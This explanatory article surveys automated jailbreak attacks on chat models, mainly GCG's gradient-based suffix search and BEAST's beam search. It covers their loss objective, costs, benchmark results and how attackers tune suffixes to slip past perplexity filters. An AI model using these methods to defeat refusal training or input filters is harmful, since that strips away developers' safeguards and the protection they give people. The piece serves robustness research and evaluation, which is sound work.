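# Automated jailbreak attacks that take minutes on one GPU

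## Refusal training and the slow gradient search that came first

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Llama to refuse requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply anyway. People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand, using role-play scenes and trick instructions, and shared the ones that worked. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) treated jailbreaking as a search problem. Its program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a short string of tokens to a request and keeps altering that string until the model complies. GCG broke several open models, but a single request could take more than an hour on a data-centre graphics card. The faster attacks published since 2024 mostly keep GCG's objective and test requests but replace its search method.

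### Tokens, probabilities and refusals

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, given all the tokens so far. A sampling routine picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A chatbot repeats this a few hundred times to write a reply. The probability of a phrase is the probabilities of its tokens multiplied together, each computed given the tokens before it. For example, if "good" has probability 0.5 as the next token, and "morning" has probability 0.4 after "good", then "good morning" has probability 0.2.

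A chat model is a language model with a template around the conversation. Markers in the template separate the user's message from the developer's standing instructions and from the place where the reply starts, and the user controls only the message. The model learns to answer questions through fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its predictions). Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It makes the tokens that open an apology very likely after a harmful request, and the tokens that open an answer very unlikely, but it doesn't remove what the model learned earlier. Zou and colleagues describe this sort of alignment as after-the-fact repair of models that can already produce the harmful content.

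In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give OpenAI's own account of refusal training and its main weakness. Traditional training teaches the model either to comply fully or to answer with something like "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that," depending on the intent that the wording suggests. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical information about igniting pyrotechnics in two wordings. It answered fully when the question was phrased like an engineering exercise but refused when it was phrased a little more bluntly. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to multiply a score for the reply's safety by a score for its helpfulness, so a safe partial answer can receive a higher reward than a bare refusal. Other developers have moved in the same direction, though *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards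 constructive alternatives, still describes training to refuse as the most common approach to safety.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a slight change in the input would change the output. An attacker with probability access sees the model's probabilities for various next tokens but not its internals. An attacker with black-box access sees only the text the model returns.

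The middle level has no settled name. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of a system, "black-box" for minimal or no knowledge, and "gray-box" for the range in between. Its definition of query access covers an attacker who receives "labels or model confidences", but the two are very different for a jailbreak search. An attacker who sees a probability rise from one in a million to one in a thousand knows that the last change helped, while one who sees only two identical refusals can't tell whether it did.

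White-box attacks on chat models are worth studying even though, as *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) points out, somebody who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and doesn't need an adversarial suffix. A suffix found on an open model sometimes works on a closed one, where the attacker can't access the weights. NIST also notes that the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

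### The objective that suffix attacks share

An automated search needs a number that falls as the attack gets closer to working. GCG fixes a target string, a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and looks for an adversarial suffix (tokens added after the request) that makes the reply likely to begin with that string. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, call this the affirmation objective. It assumes that a reply which opens with compliance will usually continue that way. Whether the model gives a harmful answer would be a poor measure for the search, because it is only a yes or no and checking it takes a full reply.

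Zou and colleagues considered two other targets, a complete harmful answer and the first token alone. A complete answer would require one exact text when many would do, and it would tie the suffix to one request. With only the first token as the target, a suffix could make "Sure" more likely by changing the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke. Restating the request in the target keeps the search on topic.

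Write $x$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $t_1,\dots,t_H$ for the tokens of the target. The loss, the number that the search tries to make small, is the average negative log-probability of the target tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(t_i \mid x, s, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Each term is zero when the model assigns the token a probability of 1 and grows as the token becomes less likely. The formula uses logarithms because a phrase's probability is a product of many small numbers, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

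In a hypothetical example, a cookery chatbot's owner has trained it to refuse questions about soup. A user asks about soup, and the attack's target is the three tokens "Happy", "to", "help". The table gives invented probabilities under two suffixes.

| Target token | Probability, first suffix | Negative log | Probability, second suffix | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
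| to | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| help | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Average | | 1.84 | | 0.80 |

The second suffix does better, raising the chance of the complete phrase from 0.4% to 9%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first token, where refusal training had made "Sorry" more likely. The attacker can compute either loss without having the model generate any text, because one forward pass (a single run of the model over the request, the suffix and the target) gives all three probabilities.

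This objective takes slightly different forms in different papers. Zou and colleagues use the total instead of the average, which doesn't change the ranking of suffixes when the target is fixed. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the BEAST attack, uses the exponential of the average. This is the perplexity of the target, 6.3 under the first suffix and 2.2 under the second, and it also leaves the ranking unchanged.

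### One step of GCG

The search starts from a meaningless placeholder, usually twenty exclamation marks, and changes one token per step. Ideally, each step would try every possible swap and keep the best. With twenty positions and a vocabulary of at least 30,000 tokens, that would take at least 600,000 forward passes per step, so GCG uses gradients to shortlist swaps.

A gradient measures how the loss responds to a slight change in the input, which is awkward to define for text because a token can't be changed slightly. GCG therefore writes each suffix token as a long list of zeros with a single one in the current token's place. The model's first layer does arithmetic on that list, so calculus can be used to estimate whether the loss would rise or fall, and how steeply, if a small amount of another token were mixed into that position. One forward pass and one backward pass (which traces the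 loss back through the network to the input) produce these estimates for every position and every token in the vocabulary at once.

For each of the twenty positions, GCG keeps the 256 tokens with the most promising slopes, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It draws 512 of these at random, each producing a candidate suffix that differs from the current one in a single token. GCG then computes each candidate's loss with an ordinary forward pass, and the candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix. Zou and colleagues repeated this for 500 steps.

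In the soup example, suppose that the suffix is "lamp river seven" and the loss is 1.84. The slopes suggest replacing "river" with "menu" and "seven" with "ladle". Forward passes show that "menu" raises the loss to 1.95, while "ladle" lowers it to 0.80, so the suffix becomes "lamp river ladle" and the next step starts from there. The first suggestion was wrong because a slope measures the effect of blending in a tiny amount of the new token, while a real swap replaces the whole token. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), whose method still runs GCG's step inside a wider search, states explicitly that gradient scores are used only to propose replacements and the full loss is used to choose between them.

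The published pseudocode compares the 512 candidates only with one another, not with the suffix they came from, so the loss can go up if every sampled candidate is worse than that suffix. The search is also greedy in that it keeps only one candidate at each step and discards the other 511, even though some of them might have led to better suffixes later.

### AdvBench and the 2023 results

To measure the attack, Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench. It has two halves: 500 harmful strings, which the attacker must make the model output exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours, phrased as instructions, which the model only has to attempt. The themes include threats, discrimination, misinformation and cybercrime. The team wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours by hand. They then showed samples of five to a Vicuna model without refusal training, which generated the rest, ten at a time. Most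 later papers use the behaviours, often just the first hundred. (Counts differ a little: *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (2024) trains on 520 AdvBench requests.)

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test requests for which a judge decides the attack worked. ASR@k allows k attempts per request. For behaviours, Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, using human judgement where needed. Many later papers use keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. For example, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I apologize" and "As an". Keyword matching takes little compute and is easy to reproduce,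 but it counts a harmless reply as a success if the reply avoids every phrase on the list.

The original experiments attacked two open models, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, each with about seven billion weights. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT and presumably learned its refusals from them. Meta gave Llama-2-Chat its own safety training. The table compares GCG with AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that differs mainly in choosing one position in advance at each step and trying swaps only there. All figures are success rates in percent, as Zou and colleagues reported them.

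| Model and method | Exact string | One suffix per behaviour | Shared suffix, 25 training behaviours | Shared suffix, 100 new behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

The behaviours were too easy to elicit from Vicuna for the results to separate the methods. On Llama-2, being able to change any position helped a good deal, with the same number of forward passes. In the last and oddest entry, a single suffix fitted to 25 behaviours did better on 100 new ones (84%) than suffixes that GCG had tailored to one behaviour each (56%). The program finds the shared suffix by summing the loss over several requests, adding a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. This may simply be a better way to search.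 Shared suffixes are also less unusual than they seem. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes for Google's small Gemma 2 model, each against a single request, and found that most worked on more than 2% of a pool of 741 harmful instructions, and the strongest on 20 to 60%.

The paper became famous for transfer, the use of a suffix found on one model against another. Zou and colleagues fitted suffixes to Vicuna and a related open model, Guanaco, then tried them on commercial chatbots with 388 test behaviours. They counted a behaviour as broken if any of several suffixes worked. By that measure, the attack broke 86.6% of the behaviours on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. They cautioned that the GPT figures might make the attack look stronger than it is, because Vicuna was trained on data from ChatGPT and may share its weaknesses. They told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic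 about the results before publication and expected the printed examples to stop working.

These numbers are dated and were never very firm. Zhao and colleagues reran GCG on Llama-2 with the same nominal settings and got 69% on single behaviours, compared with 56% in the original paper. Results on newer models vary widely. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the judge and measured 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. They take this as evidence that larger models resist better, which may be right, but the three models come from different companies with different safety training. The team also ran a reduced search of 200 steps with 100 candidates each, so the 4.0% doesn't show how well GPT-OSS-20B would resist the full attack.

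### Where the time goes

The original paper reported no running times. Zhao and colleagues timed GCG on one A100, a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory, at 4.8 seconds per step for Vicuna and 9.2 seconds for Llama-2. At those speeds, 500 steps on one request take 40 minutes for Vicuna and 77 minutes for Llama-2. *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs* gives about two hours for 1,000 steps on the same kind of card. An exhaustive search, which the gradients avoid, would take about three hours per step at Zhao's speed for Llama-2.

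GCG spends most of its computation scoring candidates, not calculating gradients. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the computation an attack needs in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic additions and multiplications a processor performs, because that count does not depend on the GPU. By the usual approximation, a forward pass takes two FLOPs per weight per token, and a backward pass takes twice as many. For a model with seven billion weights and a text of 100 tokens, a forward pass therefore takes about 1.4 trillion FLOPs. Each GCG step computes one gradient, equivalent to about three forward passes, and then runs 512 more passes to score the candidates, so the gradient accounts for less than 1% of the computation. Jain and colleagues count 513,000 model evaluations for a GCG run against two models, or 513 per step for each model. They estimate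 that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than comparable attacks on image classifiers, where the input is continuous and a few gradient steps can be enough.

An attack that only dropped the gradient would need less access to the model but take almost as long. To be faster, it has to score fewer candidates or score them with less computation. Zhao and colleagues tried the second approach, using a much smaller model, GPT-2, to screen candidates. At every step GPT-2 scores all 512 candidates, and both models score a small random sample. The more closely their rankings of the sample agree, the fewer of GPT-2's top-ranked candidates the program passes to the large model. On Llama-2 this cut the time per step from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds, and success on single behaviours rose from 69% to 81%. The team suspects that the added randomness helps a greedy search continue when it would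 otherwise get stuck.

Better code and newer GPUs have also made GCG faster. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that plain GCG on Llama 3 takes about 1.3 seconds per step on an H100, the A100's successor, or about 11 minutes for 500 steps. Its software stores the model's work on the unchanging start of the prompt and reuses it for every candidate. In *Sockpuppetting* (2026), attacks on 100 prompts took 18 to 24 A100-hours per model, or 11 to 14 minutes per prompt. A claim that a new attack is a hundred times faster than GCG therefore means little unless the reader knows which GPU, model and implementation were used to time GCG.

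### Why the suffixes are gibberish

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, with fragments of code, stray punctuation and partial words from several languages. This is because the loss contains only the probability of the target. As *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) points out, it has no term that constrains the suffix's fluency, and hardly any of the possible twenty-token strings are sentences. Suffixes occasionally make some sense anyway; Zou and colleagues found a fragment in one that roughly asked the model to begin its answer with "Sure", although nobody had written that instruction.

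A defender can look for this by measuring the perplexity of the prompt, as we did above for the target. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores high, but a small change to the text can shift the score a lot. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that under GPT-2, the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, and doubling the final "d" raises it to 1,045.

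Jain and colleagues built a filter on this idea in 2023. It blocked every prompt with a higher perplexity than any plain AdvBench request. A second version checked the prompt in windows of ten tokens, so that a fluent request could not offset the high perplexity of a garbled suffix. Across five open models, at most 1% of GCG's prompts got past the plain filter and none got past the windowed one. But the plain filter also blocked about 6% of harmless instructions, and the windowed one about 9%. The researchers judged that too many to reject outright and suggested sending suspicious prompts on to further checks.

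An attacker who knows about the filter can add the suffix's own perplexity to the loss. Jain and colleagues tested this with GCG and found that it had difficulty optimising for both goals at once. With a weight of 0.1 on perplexity, the prompts nearly always passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. With any larger weight, the attack stopped working. Shortening the suffix from twenty tokens to ten helped somewhat: the attack then succeeded 52% of the time on average, and 32% of the prompts passed the windowed filter. The researchers limited their optimism about filtering to attacks that used the optimisers available at the time.

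The filter catches fewer kinds of attack than those detection rates suggest, because it detects only text that reads unnaturally. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a related problem, instructions hidden in text that a model retrieves. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well there against a beam-search attack that produced unreadable tokens, but poorly against an attack whose prompts a person could read.

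## BEAST: beam search in one GPU minute

In February 2024, Sadasivan and colleagues at the University of Maryland published BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack). It keeps GCG's objective but builds the suffix from left to right, one token at a time, choosing among tokens that the attacked model rates as plausible. BEAST scores fewer than 9,000 candidates per request, compared with about a quarter of a million for GCG. Its suffixes also look more like ordinary text than GCG's, almost all of which a simple perplexity filter catches. With one minute on one GPU for each request, BEAST broke Vicuna-7B on 89% of test requests, but Llama-2 on only 9%.

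### From beam search to BEAST

Beam search is an old method for finding a probable sequence when there are too many to check. A program that always takes the most likely next token can miss the most likely phrase. Suppose the next token is "good" with probability 0.5 or "happy" with probability 0.4. The most likely token after "good" is "morning", at 0.4, and after "happy" it is "birthday", at 0.9. Taking the most likely token each time gives "good morning", with a probability of 0.20, although "happy birthday" has a probability of 0.36. A beam search of width two keeps both first words, extends both and finds "happy birthday". A search of width k extends each of its k partial texts, ranks all the extensions and keeps the best k. It can still miss the best sequence if the beginning of that sequence doesn't rank among the best k.

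Unlike ordinary beam search, BEAST draws a few next tokens at random instead of considering the whole vocabulary. It also ranks the extended texts by how likely they make the target string, not by their own probability.

The attacker chooses how many partial suffixes to keep ($k_1$), how many next tokens to try for each ($k_2$) and the final suffix length. The paper sets both $k_1$ and $k_2$ to a single value, k, and uses 40-token suffixes for jailbreaks. The search then runs as follows.

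1. Run the model on the developer's instructions and the request, leaving the user's message open, so that the model predicts how the user would carry on. Sample $k_1$ different tokens from those probabilities. Each one starts a partial suffix.
2. For each partial suffix, get the model's next-token probabilities and sample $k_2$ different tokens. This gives $k_1 \times k_2$ candidates, each one token longer than before.
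3. For each candidate, close the user's message with the template's marker and compute the perplexity of the target string as the start of the reply.
4. Keep the $k_1$ candidates with the lowest perplexity and return to step 2, until the suffixes reach full length.

If $B_{l-1}$ is the set of suffixes kept at length $l-1$, and $V_s$ is the set of tokens sampled after suffix $s$, then the next set is

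$$B_l = \text{the } k_1 \text{ elements of } \{\, s \oplus v : s \in B_{l-1},\ v \in V_s \,\} \text{ with the lowest } \mathrm{PPL}(t \mid x, s \oplus v)$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text, $x$ is the request and $t$ is the target. The program also remembers the best-scoring suffix it has met at any length from two tokens up, and returns that one. A suffix that peaks at 25 tokens therefore doesn't get worse because the search went on to 40.

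### Two rounds on a five-token model

In a simplified example, the cookery chatbot that refuses to discuss soup has a vocabulary of five tokens: "soup", "please", "tonight", "Happy" and "Sorry". The request is "soup" and the target is "Happy". Because the target is one token, its perplexity is one divided by its probability. With no suffix, the chatbot begins its reply with "Happy" 1% of the time, so the perplexity is 100.

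In this example, k is 2. The first table gives invented probabilities for the next token of the user's message and shows which tokens the sampler draws.

| User's message so far | soup | please | tonight | Happy | Sorry | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 | please, tonight |
| soup please | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | tonight, soup |
| soup tonight | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | please, Happy |
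| soup tonight Happy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | tonight, please |
| soup tonight please | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Happy, soup |

The beam starts with the two words in the first row, "please" and "tonight". BEAST keeps both without scoring them. In each of the first two rounds, it extends each sequence in the beam in two ways and scores the four resulting candidates.

| Round | Suffix | Probability that the reply opens with "Happy" | Perplexity | Kept |
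|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | please tonight | 0.04 | 25 | no |
| 1 | please soup | 0.02 | 50 | no |
| 1 | tonight please | 0.10 | 10 | yes |
| 1 | tonight Happy | 0.20 | 5 | yes |
| 2 | tonight Happy tonight | 0.16 | 6.25 | no |
| 2 | tonight Happy please | 0.25 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | tonight please Happy | 0.40 | 2.5 | yes |
| 2 | tonight please soup | 0.05 | 20 | no |

"Please" is the most likely first word, but both of its extensions score badly, so the search drops that branch in round 1. The best suffix in round 2 extends "tonight please", the second-best suffix from round 1. A greedy search would have kept only "tonight Happy" and ended at a perplexity of 4 instead of 2.5.

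In the two tables, "Happy" has probability 0.45 as the user's next word after "soup tonight please" but 0.10 as the first word of the chatbot's reply, because refusal training affects what follows the marker that opens the reply. BEAST proposes tokens using the probabilities before that marker and scores them using the probabilities after it.

### Where the speed comes from

The first token needs no scoring, so a 40-token suffix takes 39 scored rounds. That makes 9 × 39 = 351 scorings with k = 3 and 225 × 39 = 8,775 with k = 15. GCG scores 512 candidates in each of its 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, about 29 times as many as BEAST with k = 15. On Vicuna-7B, Sadasivan and colleagues measured 10 seconds for a run with k = 3 and 2.65 minutes for one with k = 15.

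BEAST is fast because it scores so few candidates. The BEAST paper and *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding prompts that activate particular features inside a model, both attribute the speed to avoiding gradients. That can't be most of the explanation, since the gradient makes up less than 1% of GCG's computation. BEAST also isn't unusually fast at scoring each candidate. Its run with k = 15 works out to 18 milliseconds per candidate on the team's workstation card, while Zhao and colleagues' timing of GCG on Vicuna works out to about 9 milliseconds on a faster A100.

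*ADAPT* also points out a smaller way to reduce computation. A language model predicts each token in a text using only the tokens before it. One forward pass over the request, suffix and target therefore gives the probabilities of the target tokens and, at the suffix's last token, the probabilities needed to extend the suffix. With k = 15, this removes 15 of every 240 passes.

Dropping the gradient does help with memory and software. A backward pass has to store intermediate results that a forward pass can discard. BEAST also runs on a 24-gigabyte card, though it then takes slightly more than a minute. It can also use the programs that companies use to serve chatbots, which don't support gradients. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache*, timed BEAST on 50 requests with k = 15 and 20-token suffixes. Their plain version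 took 23 to 26 minutes on two A100s. A version using the serving program SGLang took 6 to 9.5 minutes, or 7 to 11 seconds per request.

Much of the waste comes from processing the same request again for every candidate. The usual remedy is to store the model's computations for the request, but ordinary implementations copy them for each candidate, and with BEAST's large batches Wang and colleagues ran out of memory on all five models they tried. Their method stores one copy and expands it briefly, layer by layer, which cut the runs to 14 or 15 minutes without noticeably changing success rates.

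### What beam size trades off

A larger k gives the search more candidates to choose from, but the number of scorings grows with the square of k. On Vicuna-7B, raising k from 3 to 15 increased the success rate from 66% to 98% and the time from 10 seconds to 159. The number of scorings grew 25-fold but the time only 16-fold, presumably because a GPU works more efficiently on larger batches.

The suffix also becomes less readable. Three tokens drawn from the model's probabilities will mostly fit the sentence, but fifteen different ones must include less likely tokens, and the search then keeps whichever best lower the loss, however odd they look. Typical suffixes begin like a user's instructions about format or length, then break down into stray words and punctuation. The official code for *BEAST* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) has an option to make them more fluent, in which the model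 writes several tokens in each round and the search chooses only one of them adversarially.

Under a time limit, a wider beam also produces a shorter suffix. A full run with k = 15 takes 2.65 minutes, so one minute allows about 15 of the 40 tokens if the pace is even. The 89% on Vicuna-7B comes from runs cut short this way. For the slower Vicuna-13B, the team reduced k to 9 in the one-minute test because a beam of 15 couldn't add enough tokens in time.

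Widening the beam raises the success rate less on a model that refuses more firmly. On Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 40%, 50% and 54% for beam widths of 5, 10 and 15.

### Gradient-free does not mean black-box

BEAST is a probability-access attack. It reads the model's probabilities in every round but computes no gradients. It needs the next-token distribution inside the user's message and the probability of each target token at the start of the reply, even when that probability is tiny. A chat service that returns only text provides neither.

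The literature labels BEAST inconsistently. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) uses "gray-box" for attacks that see the model's output scores but not its weights. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists BEAST among white-box attacks. The white-box label describes how people run BEAST in practice, since the easiest way to get a full set of probabilities is to download the model. Someone who faces a text-only service has to run the search on an open model and hope that the suffix transfers, which Sadasivan and colleagues report it sometimes does.

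### The one-minute test

Sadasivan and colleagues attacked seven open models with the first 100 AdvBench requests, using one RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. They generated five responses to each finished prompt and counted the attack as a success if at least one response contained none of 28 refusal phrases. The figures are therefore ASR@5 under keyword matching, a generous measure.

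Three other attacks were given the same time limits. PAIR has a language model repeatedly rewrite the request, using the target's replies as feedback. The other two are both called AutoDAN. Liu and colleagues' version evolves a population of prompts from handwritten jailbreaks, while Zhu and colleagues' version uses gradients to write a readable suffix from left to right. PAIR and Liu's AutoDAN also called GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid service, so the time limit doesn't cover all the resources they used. For Liu's AutoDAN, these calls cost $10.25 for 50 requests. The table gives success rates in percent, with the best of the three rivals in each row.

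| Model | No attack | BEAST, 1 minute | Best rival, 1 minute | BEAST, 2 minutes | Best rival, 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7 | 89 | 46 | 96 | 56 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1 | 82 | 44 | 93 | 64 |
| Mistral-7B | 43 | 83 | 68 | 87 | 82 |
| Guanaco-7B | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Falcon-7B | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-7B | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 6 |

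We can learn very little about the attack from the Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia results, because those models complied with 93 to 99% of the requests without it. Mistral-7B's 83% also looks less impressive given that it complied with 43% when nobody attacked it. The main evidence for BEAST comes from the two Vicuna models, where one minute of search raised the rate by more than 80 percentage points.

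Keyword matching can count useless replies as successes. To check for this, the team showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 50 of its prompts, made with k = 15, along with Vicuna-7B's responses. Five workers judged each pair and were told to ignore the suffix when deciding whether the response answered the request. They judged 96% of the prompts successful, compared with 98% by keyword matching. This supports the Vicuna-7B figures but doesn't show that keyword matching is reliable for other models, which may start to comply and then refuse.

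The paper's abstract contrasts BEAST's 89% success rate in one minute with a gradient-based baseline that took over an hour to reach 70%. That baseline is Zhu's attack, *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which averaged 66 minutes per request on Vicuna-7B with no time limit. Readers could easily mistake it for GCG, which the team didn't time. The 66-minute average also fits the paper's claim that BEAST is 25 to 65 times faster than gradient-based attacks, since 66 minutes is about 25 times 2.65 minutes and 66 times one minute.

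An hour also seems slow for that method. Wang and colleagues' own version, limited to 20-token suffixes, got through 50 requests in under 90 minutes on two A100s. Without a time limit, one rival did about as well as BEAST. Liu's AutoDAN, with help from GPT-4, reached 100% on Vicuna-7B in 2.87 minutes per request, while BEAST reached 98% in 2.65 minutes.

### Getting past a perplexity filter

Because BEAST samples from the model's own predictions, its suffixes should be harder to detect than GCG's. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this with the plain perplexity filter from Jain and colleagues, which had stopped nearly all of GCG's prompts. The filter reduced BEAST's success rate from 89% to 70% in the one-minute test on Vicuna-7B.

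Raising the time limit to two minutes, or removing it, left the success rate under the filter at 70%. This is probably because the best beam size under the filter, a compromise between success and readability, is k = 7. A run of that size needs only 1,911 scorings, which should fit inside a minute. The team didn't test the stricter, windowed version of the filter.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) does test a windowed filter. The filter estimates probabilities by counting how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a huge collection of text, without a neural network, and blocks a prompt if any stretch of eight tokens is too improbable. Its threshold is set to let through 99.9% of natural text. Across ten models, the filter cut GCG's success rate to 3% or less on every model, while BEAST's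 average fell only from 10% to 9%. So BEAST's suffixes do resemble ordinary text by an independent measure, although only 10% of its attacks succeeded without the filter, which left few to block.

### One suffix for many requests

BEAST can also look for a single suffix that works on several requests. The difficulty is in proposing tokens, because a word that continues one request naturally may make no sense after another. Sadasivan and colleagues add up the model's raw scores (logits) for each token across all the requests, and convert the sums into one set of probabilities. If $p_j(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ after request $j$, this amounts to sampling from

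$$p(v) \propto \prod_j p_j(v)$$

Multiplying the probabilities favours tokens that are fairly likely after every request. With two requests, a token with probabilities 0.5 and 0.001 gets a weight of 0.0005, while a token with probability 0.1 after both gets 0.01, twenty times as much. The search then scores each candidate by the sum of its losses over the requests, and otherwise runs as before.

The team made two such suffixes, each from ten of the first twenty AdvBench requests, and tested them on the remaining eighty. With k = 15, the average success rate on Vicuna-7B was 95% for requests used in the search and 84% for unseen ones. On Vicuna-13B, the rates were 80% and 68%. Beam size mattered more for the larger model, where k = 10 gave only 48% on unseen requests.

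Scoring a candidate suffix on ten requests takes ten times the computation of scoring it on one, so finding a shared suffix takes about as much computation as finding ten separate ones. The shared suffix can then be reused without another search, so an attacker with many requests can spend far less than a minute on each, at least against a model as weakly defended as Vicuna.

### Other uses of the same search

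The search works with any score that the attacker can compute from the model's probabilities. To provoke false answers, the team looked for suffixes that make the model's own answer as improbable as possible. On questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, human raters found that Vicuna-7B's share of wrong answers rose from 37% to 52%, and Llama-2's from 41% to 53%. The team also used BEAST for membership inference, which means determining whether a text was in a model's training data. The search extends the text with tokens that keep its perplexity low, on the theory that this is easier for text the model has seen. The gains were small. One standard detector's average score rose from 56.4 to 59.1, on a scale where 50 is guessing, but its score on Llama-2 fell from 69.7 to 58.3.

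### Llama 2 and the later re-tests

Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge the result on Llama-2-7B as a limitation and attribute it to the model's careful fine-tuning. Doubling the time raised the success rate only from 9% to 12%. Four later papers give figures for both BEAST and GCG on the same model. They mostly use HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests with a trained judge. The table shows success rates in percent.

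| Source | Requests | Responses and judge | BEAST, Vicuna | BEAST, Llama-2-7B | GCG, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boreiko and colleagues | 300, HarmBench | one, trained judge | 32 (13B) | 3 | 36 |
| Nurlanov and colleagues | HarmBench | trained judge | 12 | 0 | 44 |
| Li and colleagues | 520, AdvBench | one, two language models must agree | 25 | 6 | 38 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50, HarmBench | ten, language model | 94 | 39 | 64 |

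The absolute success rates vary widely. Wang and colleagues allow ten responses per request, which helps any attack. Boreiko and colleagues allow one, and put Llama-2's safety instructions in front of every model, including Vicuna. Nurlanov and colleagues took their figures for existing attacks from earlier work. The rates also depend heavily on the judge. On Llama-3.2-3B, Li and colleagues measured 58% for BEAST by keyword matching and 15% when two language models had to agree that the response was harmful.

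However, GCG beats BEAST on Llama-2 by at least 25 points in every row. BEAST's time limit can't explain the gap in Boreiko's test, because the team removed it and let the attack run to 40 tokens with k = 15. GCG's results also show that suffix attacks can work on Llama-2.

A plausible explanation is that BEAST's shortcuts keep it from finding the suffixes it needs. In each round it tries at most 15 continuations of each partial suffix, all likely under the model, whereas GCG can propose any token in the vocabulary. BEAST can remove a token from the suffix only by dropping that whole branch of the search, while GCG can replace any token at any step. Vicuna's refusals are weak enough that neither restriction matters much. The papers don't isolate these effects, so this explanation is a guess. The pattern also has exceptions, such as the small Llama-3.2-1B, on which Boreiko's team measured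 14% for BEAST and 1% for GCG.

The best estimate of BEAST's speed advantage over GCG comes from settings where the two attacks succeed equally often. On Llama-3-8B, with the same software and hardware for both, Wang and colleagues found that BEAST reached a 54% success rate on the 50 requests in 14 minutes, while GCG took 73. At 50%, the times were 9 and 40 minutes. That makes BEAST four to five times faster, but the sample was small and GCG scored far fewer candidates per step than in its original form. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 attacks, including BEAST, using the same FLOP budget for each.

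## Random search on the model's output probabilities

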